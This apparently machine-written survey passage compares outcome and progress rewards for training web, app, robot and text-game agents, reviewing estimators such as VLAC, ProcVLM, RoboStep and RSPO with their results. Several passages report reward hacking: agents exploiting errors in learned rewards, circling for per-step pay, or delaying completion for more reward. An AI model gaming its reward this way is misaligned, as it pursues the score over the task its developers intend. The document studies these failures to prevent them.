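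### How far does the outcome reward get alone?

For the same experiments, the table shows the gain in percentage points from rewarding outcomes alone, and the further gain from rewarding progress as well. The starting point is the model after imitation training for ProgRM and MiRA, and the base model for the others.

| Experiment | Gain from outcomes | Further gain with progress |
|---|---|---|
| ProgRM, shared steps | 2.7 | 0.7 |
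| ProgRM, app's milestones | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| ADMIRE, 3B, AndroidWorld | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| ADMIRE, 7B, AndroidWorld | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| MiRA, Gemma3-12B | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| MiRA, Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 2.4 |
| Grouped scores, OSWorld | 7.8 | 4.1 |

In five of the seven rows, the outcome reward contributed more than the progress reward added to it. The strongest evidence for using outcome rewards alone comes from Llama-3.1-8B on website tasks, where MiRA scored 41.2% and WebRL 38.8%. Each score has a standard error of a little over one point, so the gap could be chance. The WebRL paper reports 42.4% for the same model, higher than MiRA's result, but with longer training. Wang and colleagues cite WebAgent-R1, a 2025 system, as showing that end-to-end reinforcement learning can beat imitation on web tasks, but that comparison doesn't show whether outcome or progress rewards work better.

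Training the 7-billion-parameter model on AndroidWorld with the outcome reward lowered its success rate on MobileMiniWob++ from 57.6% to 51.1%, while every reward that included progress raised that rate.

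## Can a vision model judge how far a robot has got?

Outside a simulator, a progress estimator for a robot putting a cup on a shelf often has only camera images and an instruction to work from. It has no equivalent of a web page's address, which a program can read to see where a web agent is. Like the estimators for websites and apps, it learns from recorded attempts, so its scores depend on how those recordings were labelled.

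### Four ways to label progress

The easiest progress label to produce is the share of time elapsed, which requires no annotation. In a 20-second demonstration, the frame at 5 seconds gets 0.25. This label is reasonable when the robot moves steadily towards its goal.

Suppose, though, that the robot drops the cup on the way, picks it up again and still succeeds. The table compares the time label with one based on four equal stages: reaching the cup, grasping it, carrying it to the shelf and putting it down.

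| Time | Situation | Share of time | Stage label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | The robot has grasped the cup | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 8 s | The cup is at the shelf | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 9 s | The cup has fallen back to the table | 0.45 | 0 |
| 14 s | The robot has grasped the cup again | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20 s | The cup is on the shelf | 1 | 1 |

The time label rises even while the cup is falling, and the two grasps get labels of 0.20 and 0.70 although the robot has the same work left after each. Stage labels avoid both errors, but a person or a model has to mark where each stage begins and ends. Within a stage, the label can rise with time or with visible movement.

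A label can also compare two frames, so that the estimator predicts only how much closer to the goal the second one is. Or it can record which of two whole attempts was better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, describe Robometer, an estimator that combines such comparisons with time labels and was trained on over a million recordings. Comparing attempts can teach an estimator to score failures below successes, but it doesn't show when an attempt went wrong.

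### VLAC: scoring the change between two images

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLAC, a model that takes two images and a written goal. It returns a positive number if the second image is closer to the goal than the first, and a negative number if it is further away. With a separate prompt, it also judges whether the task is complete.

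The labels still come from time. If the first image is frame i of a demonstration with T frames, and the second comes Δt frames later, the label is

c = Δt / (T − i)

This is the share of the remaining task completed between the two images. In a 20-second demonstration, going from 5 to 10 seconds scores 5/15, or 0.33, and going back scores −5/10, or −0.5, so a robot can't gain by moving back and forth if the model's scores are accurate. The formula also gives much more reward near the end, since the last second scores 1 and the first only 0.05.

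Zhai and colleagues assume that every demonstration is successful and efficient. The recording with the dropped cup would violate that assumption, because the pair from 8 to 14 seconds would be labeled +0.5 even though the robot lost progress. They train the model to recognize lost progress by showing it pairs in reverse order. In 5% of samples, they attach a goal from another task and set the label to zero, so that the model doesn't treat movement alone as progress. They also set the label to zero when the two images barely differ. The training data included more than 3,000 hours of human video and 1,200 hours of public robot recordings.

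For reinforcement learning on real robots, a VLAC model with 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards, and a smaller one, already trained on about 100 demonstrations, controlled the arm. On four tasks (scooping rice, unfolding a mat, moving a bowl and sweeping up rubbish), success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. The final success rates without human help were 100%, 80%, 80% and 90%, from ten trials each.

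This shows that a robot can learn from VLAC's rewards, but not how much the progress scores contributed, because Zhai and colleagues don't report results for a robot trained only on the completion signal. With only ten trials, chance could also have affected the results a lot. Adding human help raised success on three of the four tasks, but on the rice task two of the three kinds of help lowered it, to 80% and 70%. On the bowl task, one robot needed roughly 150 episodes to reach 80%, while two robots learning together needed 325 each, which Zhai and colleagues attribute partly to the robots' different backgrounds.

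A separate test of VLAC's scoring measured how well its scores followed the order of frames in a video. When VLAC was given one example of the task, agreement was 0.89 for successful videos and 0.44 for failed ones, where 1 is perfect. Agreement should be lower for failures, because progress in a failed attempt shouldn't keep rising. But high agreement on successful videos is a weak test, since an estimator that only tracked elapsed time would score 1.

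### ProcVLM: basing the label on the procedure

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, set out to stop treating time as progress. A large vision-language model divides each recording into subtasks. Each subtask then gets a share of the total progress in proportion to

w = clip(K × d / T, 0.75, 1.25)

where K is the number of subtasks, d is the subtask's duration and T is the length of the recording. The clip function keeps w between 0.75 and 1.25, so that a slow subtask can't dominate. Within a subtask, progress rises in proportion to how much the image changes.

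Suppose a robot spends 10 of 20 seconds on repeated attempts to grasp the cup, and 3, 4 and 3 seconds on reaching, carrying and placing. If progress were labelled by elapsed time, grasping would account for 50% of it, but here it accounts for 35%. A robot that stays still gains almost no progress.

But the formula only adds progress, so the label can't decrease. If the cup falls, the image changes, so the label goes up. ProcVLM partly compensates by listing the remaining actions before it gives a score, which may help it detect that the robot has to grasp the cup again.

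The model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on about 400,000 recordings. On simulated tasks outside its training data, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the order of frames, compared with 0.72 for an estimator called RoboDopamine and 0.53 for Robometer. RoboDopamine may have been at a disadvantage, because Feng and colleagues had to give it a blank image in place of an expected image.

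Feng and colleagues then used all three estimators, each adapted to the task, to train policies with GRPO on two simulated tasks. On one, where the starting policy already did fairly well, the three trained policies finished close together, with RoboDopamine's slightly ahead. On the harder one, ProcVLM's policy did best and Robometer's came second, while RoboDopamine's barely improved. Before adaptation, Robometer had ordered frames much less accurately than RoboDopamine, so that accuracy didn't predict which of the two would be the better reward on the harder task.

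ProcVLM was also tested on a real robot that stacked bowls. It marked which parts of 50 recorded demonstrations were worth imitating, rather than rewarding new attempts. After 5,000 training steps, the robot scored 62.5% on a measure that gives partial credit, compared with 37.5% for ordinary imitation. After 10,000 steps, the scores were 83.3% and 70.8%, so the gap had halved.

### DenseReward: adding failures to the data

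An estimator trained only on successful demonstrations is unlikely to give a low score. Playing a success backwards only partly fixes this, because a cup rising into a gripper in reverse doesn't look like one slipping out. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore creates failures in a simulator. It shifts the grasp so that the gripper closes on air, twists the arm so that the object falls, and turns off collision avoidance so that the arm hits things. The progress label rises until the failure and then declines.

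The data cover a fallen cup well, with 2,295 simulated examples, but not a cup the robot has picked up again. Only 255 of the 26,579 recordings are in the simulated recovery category, and those show the robot recovering from a collision.

On Fang and colleagues' own test set, DenseReward's scores were off by 0.081 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. RoboReward-8B, the best of the other estimators, was off by 0.230. Training without the failures raised DenseReward's error to 0.131. But the test recordings came from the same sources as the training data. On recordings from real robots, the error was 0.259.

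RoboReward-8B did better than DenseReward when Liu and colleagues tested both models on 90 unfamiliar tasks, reversing the earlier result. RoboReward-8B was off by 0.185 and DenseReward by about 0.28. The two tests define progress differently, which may explain part of the reversal.

Fang and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the progress score, keeping the task-completion signal in both cases. In simulation, the progress score gave results they call "competitive or improved". On a real robot, it raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. With ten trials per policy, these gains amount to two and three more successes.

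In simulation, their reward after each short sequence of actions is based on the level of progress, not the increase. If success ends the episode and rewards aren't discounted, a robot that has almost finished can collect more reward by delaying the last movement. On the real robot, the reward also subtracts 1 for each short sequence until the task is complete, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

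### RoboStep: keeping count of the steps

A single image may not show how far a robot has got. A cup on the table looks much the same before the robot first touches it and after the robot has wiped it and put it back. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) handles this by storing the number of the current step, as a reward machine does. A language model divides the task into steps and writes a reward function for each. During training, a vision model only checks whether the current step is complete. If it classifies the step as complete, the robot gets a single bonus and training switches to the next step's reward function.

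Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks. The table shows average success.

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8.8% |
| Bonus for each completed subtask | 11.8% |
| Five vision models that score overall progress | 4.4% to 11.8% |
| RoboStep, vision model checks steps | 49.0% |
| RoboStep, program checks steps | 58.8% |
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |

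Four of the five overall estimators did worse than the outcome reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision models are better at verifying steps than at estimating progress.

The gap between 11.8% and 49.0% overstates the benefit of that change, though, because RoboStep's reward functions use the simulator's own data, such as object positions, while the overall estimators have only images. Without those functions, bonuses for completed subtasks did no better than the best overall estimator. Counting steps still mattered on a smaller set of tasks, where a program checked the steps and the policy knew the step number. Success there was 67.8% with one reward function active at a time and 42.8% with all of them active at once.

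The type of mistake the vision model makes also matters. If it wrongly classifies the cup as grasped, the reward switches to carrying, and the robot learns to move an empty gripper to the shelf. If it misses a real grasp, it can correct the mistake at the next check. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added such errors, wrongly accepting 30% of incomplete steps cut success from 94.0% to 21.8%, while wrongly rejecting 30% of completed steps cut it to 66.0%.

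Frequent checking makes false acceptances more likely. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting a step, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in ten checks is about 40%. On one group of tasks, the success rate was 31.4% with a check every 128 actions and 12.7% with a check every 16.

RoboStep can also move the count back when the robot loses progress. Zhang and colleagues disturbed trained policies on four tasks and had the vision model work out the current step again. The robot recovered in 76.0% of attempts, compared with 1.5% when the count stayed where it was. During training, however, the count as defined only goes forward.

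Policies trained in simulated copies of four real scenes succeeded in 25.0% of attempts on real robots when they received the step number and 16.7% when they didn't.

### Do estimators register lost progress?

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark for testing whether a vision model can judge how far a robot has got. The benchmark has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning medicine bottles, with labels on every frame where something goes wrong. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object, and then recovers.

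The progress label rises steadily within each stage, falls during an error, and then rises again. It never falls faster than it rose before the error. If the cup takes one second to fall, the label loses one second's worth of progress, even if the robot has to repeat ten seconds of work.

Wang and colleagues trained two estimators on these labels, an earlier stage-based method called SARM and their own method, REMORA. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier images and gives a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. When several levels look likely, it chooses the one nearest to its previous estimate. The table shows the average error in percentage points and the rank correlation with the labels.

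| Estimator | Parcels, error | Parcels, correlation | Bottles, error | Bottles, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 1.8 | 0.988 | 3.5 | 0.978 |
| REMORA, using the median level | 1.1 | 0.999 | 6.0 | 0.870 |
| REMORA, complete | 1.1 | 0.999 | 3.3 | 0.959 |

Keeping each estimate close to the previous one nearly halved the error on bottles but made no difference on parcels. Mistakes appear in 25 of the 120 bottle test recordings and in one of the 196 parcel recordings. The rule suits progress labels that never drop suddenly, but it might be slow to register a real drop in progress.

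Because these figures are averages over whole recordings, they are a poor measure of how well an estimator detects mistakes. Error frames make up about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle task, so an estimator could miss most of them and still have a low average error. All the recordings also end in success, and Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy on the scores.

Liu and colleagues' test is harder. Of its 1,101 attempts, 60% end in failure or only partial success. The estimators had to order pairs of frames from the same attempt by progress, counting scores within 0.1 of each other as equal. They also had to classify each attempt's final result as failure, partial success or success.

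| Estimator | Pairs right, successful attempts | Pairs right, other attempts | Final result right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 80.1% | 63.2% | 54.6% |
| Flora, 27B | 79.1% | 60.5% | 56.7% |
| DenseReward | 50.5% | 49.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 81.5% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Yuheng-27B | 80.9% | 69.4% | 78.7% |

In one attempt, the robot lifted a fork and then dropped it outside its box, which took the correct score from 70% to 0. Yuheng's score fell from 68% to 3%, but after the drop Robometer's score was 71% and Flora's was 50%. Yuheng had two advantages in this comparison. It received labelled images from a successful demonstration, and only GPT-6-Astra received them in the same form. The test's labels also came from the same process as Yuheng's training labels, with human checks added.

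A controlled experiment supports the case against time labels. The 27-billion-parameter Yuheng classified 50.6% of final results correctly with labels based on time, and 78.7% with labels describing what the robot had achieved. Part of this gain comes from data on failed attempts, which Liu and colleagues could include only with the second kind of label. They discuss using Yuheng to train policies but don't test this.

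### When is an estimator good enough to train on?

A vision model can judge progress accurately in successful videos and still provide poor rewards for training. Robometer ordered 80% of frame pairs correctly in successful attempts, but policies that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch with its rewards succeeded 4.4% of the time, half as often as those trained on the outcome alone. The policies that improved with VLAC, ProcVLM and DenseReward had all learned from demonstrations first. Their attempts probably resembled the estimators' training data more closely than an untrained policy's random movements would.

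An estimator is therefore ready to use as a reward when it gives low scores to the current policy's own failures and when a policy trained with it beats one trained on the outcome alone. DenseReward comes closest to passing the second test on a real robot, but with only ten trials per policy. RoboStep's results suggest that false progress deserves more attention than missed progress. The learned potentials described earlier can tolerate far less accurate judgments because their errors cancel over a rollout, but when progress rewards don't cancel, the robot keeps any reward the estimator gives by mistake.

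Accuracy can fall sharply in new scenes. When VLAC was given only a written goal, its scores had a rank correlation with frame order of 0.97 on one of its training datasets but 0.17 on an unfamiliar one. Even a different camera angle can matter. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler reward, in which the vision-language model CLIP measures the similarity between an image and the written instruction. CLIP's representations grouped images by camera angle more than by task, and the reward fluctuated even as the robot approached its goal.

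A policy in training may reach such scenes by itself, and if the estimator scores them too highly, training will lead the policy back to them, so a trainer would need to keep checking the scores against new attempts. One demonstration of the new task often helps. It raised VLAC's correlation from 0.17 to 0.64 on the unfamiliar dataset, and ProcVLM's from 0.49 to 0.91 on successful attempts at another set of tasks.

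An estimator can also help without serving as a reward. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) describes one that compares possible futures generated by a video model, so the robot can act on the best one. This raised average success by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation. A wrong score can still lead to a bad action, but it doesn't train the policy to repeat that action.

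## Do denser rewards help agents that act over many turns?

Direct comparisons of denser and sparser rewards have produced conflicting results. In one text game, the same increase in reward frequency raised the success rate by 20 percentage points with one learning algorithm and lowered it by 12 with another.

Wang and Ammanabrolu ran that experiment in TextWorld, where an agent explores rooms and handles objects by typing commands. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 3,000 episodes and tested it on 100 new games. Depending on the setting, the game's own reward function rewarded the agent on average once every 10.2 steps (only for finishing), every 2.9 steps, or every 1.2 steps. Before training, the model won 29% of games.

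| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that PPO benefits from more frequent feedback, but the middle row doesn't fit that conclusion, because the PPO agent with a reward every 2.9 steps did no better than the untrained model. They suggest that RLOO is less sensitive to reward density because its estimate of the update is unbiased.

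With 100 test games, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the drop from 41% to 29% could be chance. The gap between 29% and 58% is too large to explain that way, but it could come from one unlucky training run, since the paper reports no repeat runs. The choice of algorithm made a bigger difference than reward density. On harder TextWorld games with a reward only at the end, the same model reached 72% with PPO, 47% with RLOO and 36% with GRPO.

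### Spreading credit and concentrating it

Zhou and colleagues held more things constant. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on retail tasks from τ²-bench, like the shop exchange. For each random seed, the untrained model produced one batch of 48 rollouts. Every version of the agent then learned from that batch in a single policy update, so the versions differed only in their rewards.

One version used the binary outcome. The others used a partial score, the share of required database changes the agent had made by the end. GRPO turned this score into an advantage for the rollout, and the versions differed in which turns they applied that advantage to.

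Suppose an agent handles a customer's exchange request in seven turns, and the attempt has an advantage of 0.9. Even spreading, GRPO's usual method, gives 0.9 to every turn. Progress-based placement gives 0.9 to the turn that submitted the exchange and 0 to the other six. The shuffled control gives 0.9 to a random turn, such as the customer lookup.

Zhou and colleagues tested each version on 19 new tasks, with four attempts per task. They measured what share of the database fields that needed changing ended up correct, and averaged this over five seeds (four for the shuffled control).

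| Training | Score | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | – |
| Binary outcome | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Partial score, spread evenly | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Partial score rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1, spread evenly | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Partial score, on progress turns | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Partial score, on random turns | 0.513 | −0.016 |

Evenly spread partial credit beat the binary reward by 0.079. Rounding the partial score to three levels kept nearly all of this lead, so the benefit seems to come from breaking ties between rollouts rather than from measuring progress precisely. With the binary reward, all rollouts got the same reward in about 35% of groups, compared with 10% for the partial scores.

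Training with the binary reward made the model worse in four of five seeds. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues limited every update to the same size. An update based on fewer informative groups would then change the model just as much, but in a noisier direction.

The test score closely resembles the partial score used in training, which may exaggerate the gap. The evenly trained agent fully completed 40.3% of tasks, compared with 36.7% for the untrained model. The binary version was 5.2 percentage points below the evenly trained one, or about 35%, which is less than two points below the untrained model.

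### Why progress turns did no better than random ones

Placing the credit on the turns that made progress scored 0.053 lower than spreading it evenly, and placing it on random turns scored about as low. Zhou and colleagues attribute both results to crediting too few of the necessary steps. Lookups don't change the database, so nearly all the measured progress falls on the final write, and crediting only that turn leaves out the rest of the five to eight necessary steps. Crediting a random turn also covers at most one of them.

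The shuffled control distinguishes this explanation from the possibility that the progress measure simply credited the wrong turns. If the measure had identified the turns that mattered most, moving the credit to random turns should have made the agent worse. It didn't, but with only four seeds, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to +0.10, which is wide enough to include a real benefit from targeting.

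Zhou and colleagues recommend this control for any method said to find the important turns. In a similar test, BEACON's real milestones beat random dividing points, but BEACON also gives every turn the outcome advantage, so it never leaves most of the rollout without credit.

The coverage explanation predicts that targeting should win once a checker can see enough of the necessary steps. To estimate how many, Zhou and colleagues built a toy task with 12 turns, some of them necessary, where each necessary step counts only if the earlier ones are correct. They varied V, the share of necessary steps that the checker can score separately:

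| V | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted score minus even score | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.27 | −0.11 | +0.36 |

The crossover is near 0.8, and it stayed between 0.75 and 0.91 as the number of necessary steps varied. The shop's checker detects only one step in every five to eight, so V is 0.12 to 0.20.

An attempt to reproduce the crossover with a real model failed. Giving the training program the correct answers for lookups raised V for an 8-billion-parameter agent, but concentrating credit still never beat spreading it evenly. The figure of 0.8 therefore comes only from the toy task.

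### A second benchmark and a fairer comparison

The main retail comparison covers one update and five seeds, and the test is noisy. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of the trained agents without changing them, the scores shifted by −0.042 to +0.159, so they compare versions only within the same test session. This removes the noise that all versions share, but other noise remains.

The second benchmark provides stronger evidence. BFCL V3 tests multi-turn tool use, and its checker examines the software's state after every turn. But the checker detects only about two of the five or six necessary steps, so V is about 0.4 and spreading credit evenly should still work better. Over eight seeds, success was 3.6 points lower with credit concentrated on the steps the checker could detect than with even spreading, and 3.4 points lower with credit concentrated on random turns. With ToolACE-2-8B,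 a model from a different family, concentrating the credit lowered success by 4.8 points over 32 seeds, with a negative effect in 29 of them.

These comparisons don't give each rollout the same total credit. Even spreading gives the full advantage to every turn, so a ten-turn rollout receives ten times as much credit as one whose advantage goes to a single turn. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this mattered with ToolACE, over 20 seeds:

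| Turns that receive credit | Compared with ordinary even spreading | Compared with even spreading of the same total |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | −8.1 points | −4.8 points |
| Steps the checker can see | −5.0 points | −1.7 points |
| All tool calls | −2.3 points | +1.0 point |

For the steps the checker can see, about two-thirds of the loss came from giving less credit overall, and the remaining 1.7 points could be chance. Crediting a single turn was still clearly worse when total credit was equal. The retail experiment is closer to the single-turn case, and its updates changed the policy by similar amounts, so differences in total credit are less of a problem there.

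Progress credit can work without being spread evenly across turns. ProCredit gives each turn credit for all the progress that comes after it. Success on BFCL was 4.5 points higher with this method than with credit only on the steps the checker could detect. It was 2.5 points higher than with the same total spread evenly, though with five seeds this second difference could be chance.

A reward that gives credit for useful lookups also avoids the problem. *TRACE* (2026) rewards a search agent for making the correct answer more probable and passes this credit back to earlier turns. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test for search agents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.5 with this method and 30.0 with the outcome reward alone. It also scored 30.0 when the method was used without passing credit back. These results seem to come from single runs, but they fit the coverage explanation.

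A single update can't show how training develops. Most of the benefit of partial credit might come later, as a better agent collects better experience, and so might most of the harm. In CM2, for instance, training with turn-level credit improved the agent fastest at first and then collapsed.

### When the reward rises and success falls

In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed training for longer, on the simulated store WebShop. They trained a model to assign a reward to every step, so that the rewards in a rollout add up to an estimate of its outcome. Then they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on those rewards alone. The average reward rose steadily, but the agent's success rate rose and then fell.

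GRPO received only the sum of the step-by-step rewards, so the agent learned from a single, imperfect estimate of the final result. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit errors in a learned reward, but it provides little evidence about rewarding individual turns.

Their remedy, Reward-Swap Policy Optimization (RSPO), uses the dense reward only to find useful rollouts:

1. Copy the current agent and train the copy on the dense reward for three updates.
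2. Have the copy attempt 28 tasks eight times each, and score these rollouts by their real outcomes.
3. Update the original agent three times on the outcome reward. Seven-eighths of the data come from its own rollouts and one-eighth from the copy's most successful groups.
4. Discard the copy and repeat.

The final agent never learns directly from the dense reward, so its training does not encourage it to exploit errors in that reward. The table gives average success over three seeds.

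| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with RSPO | WebShop | WebShop with RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| 1.5B, PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GRPO | 78.4% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 92.4% | 95.3% | 75.3% | 77.3% |
| 7B, PPO | 80.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

RSPO improved all twelve results. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between seeds, but all twelve results are unlikely to have improved by chance.

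At these settings, the method collects about 2.3 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO for the same number of updates to the final agent. The extra rollouts alone don't explain the gain, though. When Liu and colleagues trained the copy on the outcome reward instead, WebShop success was 64.1%, slightly below plain GRPO.

The copy must not train on the dense reward for too long. In a separate set of runs, GRPO alone reached 61.7%, and RSPO reached 66.4% with three dense updates per cycle. With five or ten, RSPO did no better than GRPO alone. Adding strong random noise to the dense reward lowered RSPO's score to 60.9%, so the reward can be imperfect but must still be useful.

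### Dense first, then outcome only

A simpler way to finish training on the outcome reward is to switch to it partway through. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on TravelPlanner in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. In TravelPlanner, an agent searches for transport, restaurants and accommodation, then writes an itinerary that meets a list of constraints. They trained three models to imitate successful rollouts, then used GRPO with four different rewards.

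The dense reward is the share of constraints met plus bonuses for satisfying whole categories and for complete success. The category reward includes only the bonuses.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Categories and success | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Dense, then success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

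A reward for success alone came second with the smallest and largest models and was never more than 3.3 points behind the best result, though Wu and colleagues conclude that it is suboptimal. Each figure has a standard error of up to 1.6 points from testing alone, so most of these differences are uncertain. The switch gave the best result with the two smaller models and the worst with the largest.

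The dense reward lowered the largest model's average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions from 41.9% to 36.7%, while the category reward raised it slightly, to 42.9%. *Planner-R1* (2025), which also uses TravelPlanner, reports that curriculum learning alone had no measurable benefit, while shaped rewards strengthened learning and made 8-billion-parameter models the most efficient to train.

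### Faults in generated reward code

A language model can also write the dense reward as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small PPO agents in grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python function that added rewards along the way.

They found two common faults and a rarer one:

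- **Reward flooding:** The function pays for ordinary actions so often that the agent can ignore the task. One function paid 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
- **Misunderstood software:** The function uses the wrong number for an action or reads information that the environment doesn't provide.
- **Weak rewards:** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

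On the larger DoorKey map, agents with generated rewards succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points between seeds. Most of this variation came from differences in the generated reward code. Retraining with the same reward function gave nearly identical results, while results across different functions ranged from failure to near-perfect success.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair the reward functions with short training runs of 500 episodes. If the average reward was above 0.5 but success was below 20%, the system warned the language model that the agent might be exploiting the reward. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the reward might be too weak. The model could rewrite its function up to three times.

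| Task | No added reward | First function | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, small map | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| DoorKey, large map | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

The repairs worked well on the large DoorKey map and in KeyCorridor, another task with several stages. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent would have done better with no added reward.

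The diagnosis accounts for only part of the improvement. The repair prompt also listed common mistakes, which the first prompt hadn't. Without a specific diagnosis, adding that list to the raw results raised success from 68.6% to 87.6% on the large DoorKey map and from 11.5% to 70.7% in KeyCorridor.

In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the list and full documentation of the software from the start, and the errors in using it disappeared. Repair then changed average success by −5.6 to +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

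The warnings could also make rewards worse. Simulated running tasks have no success signal, so the system recorded zero success alongside high rewards every time. It kept warning of exploitation, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward.

Designers can check for some of these faults before training. Hu and colleagues accept an environment only if 14 attempts to game its progress score all earn zero and the score rises to 1 as a correct solution proceeds.

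### What could explain the differences?

The experiments with language-model agents differed in more than the density of their rewards:

| Task | Success before reinforcement learning | Source of partial credit | Where the credit went | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 29% | The game | Individual turns | PPO, RLOO |
| τ²-bench retail | 37% | Database comparison | Varied | GRPO |
| TravelPlanner | 7% to 20% | Constraint checks | Whole rollout | GRPO |
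| WebShop, dense reward alone | Not given | Learned model | Whole rollout | GRPO |

Partial credit should matter most when an agent almost never succeeds. Results on two DoorKey maps support this: generated rewards helped greatly where the task's own reward led to 2.3% success and hurt where it led to 99.8%. Partial credit for passing tests also brought a large gain on SWE-Gym, where the agent started at 4%. On TravelPlanner, imitation had already raised success to between 7% and 20%, and rewarding success alone then worked nearly as well as anything else. That experiment doesn't show how the rewards would have compared without imitation, when the models almost never succeeded.

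But a low success rate doesn't guarantee that partial credit will help. It made no difference when Zhou and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model. That model completed the necessary lookups in only 24% of rollouts, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model, so its failures differed too little for partial credit to be useful. Groups in which every rollout fails also can't explain PPO's gain from the densest reward in TextWorld, because PPO doesn't compare rollouts within a group.

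Trainers can also raise an agent's starting success rate directly with demonstrations. On a TextWorld task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85% success after 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes of reinforcement learning. Without demonstrations, it took 5,000 episodes to reach 88%.

An inaccurate signal is a good explanation for the decline on WebShop and for the failures of generated code. It can't explain why progress-based credit did badly in the shop, because the database comparison measured real changes. Poor coverage is a better explanation for that result, but it doesn't explain the results on WebShop or TravelPlanner, where every turn in a rollout received the same credit.

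The effect of the reward is hardest to separate from the effect of the algorithm. Only the TextWorld experiment combined several reward densities with more than one algorithm, and it had one run per combination. RSPO improved results with three algorithms, so its benefit probably doesn't depend on GRPO. Training settings can matter even more than the algorithm or the reward. Modecrua and colleagues attributed most of the gap between their sparse and dense rewards to a difference in learning rate.
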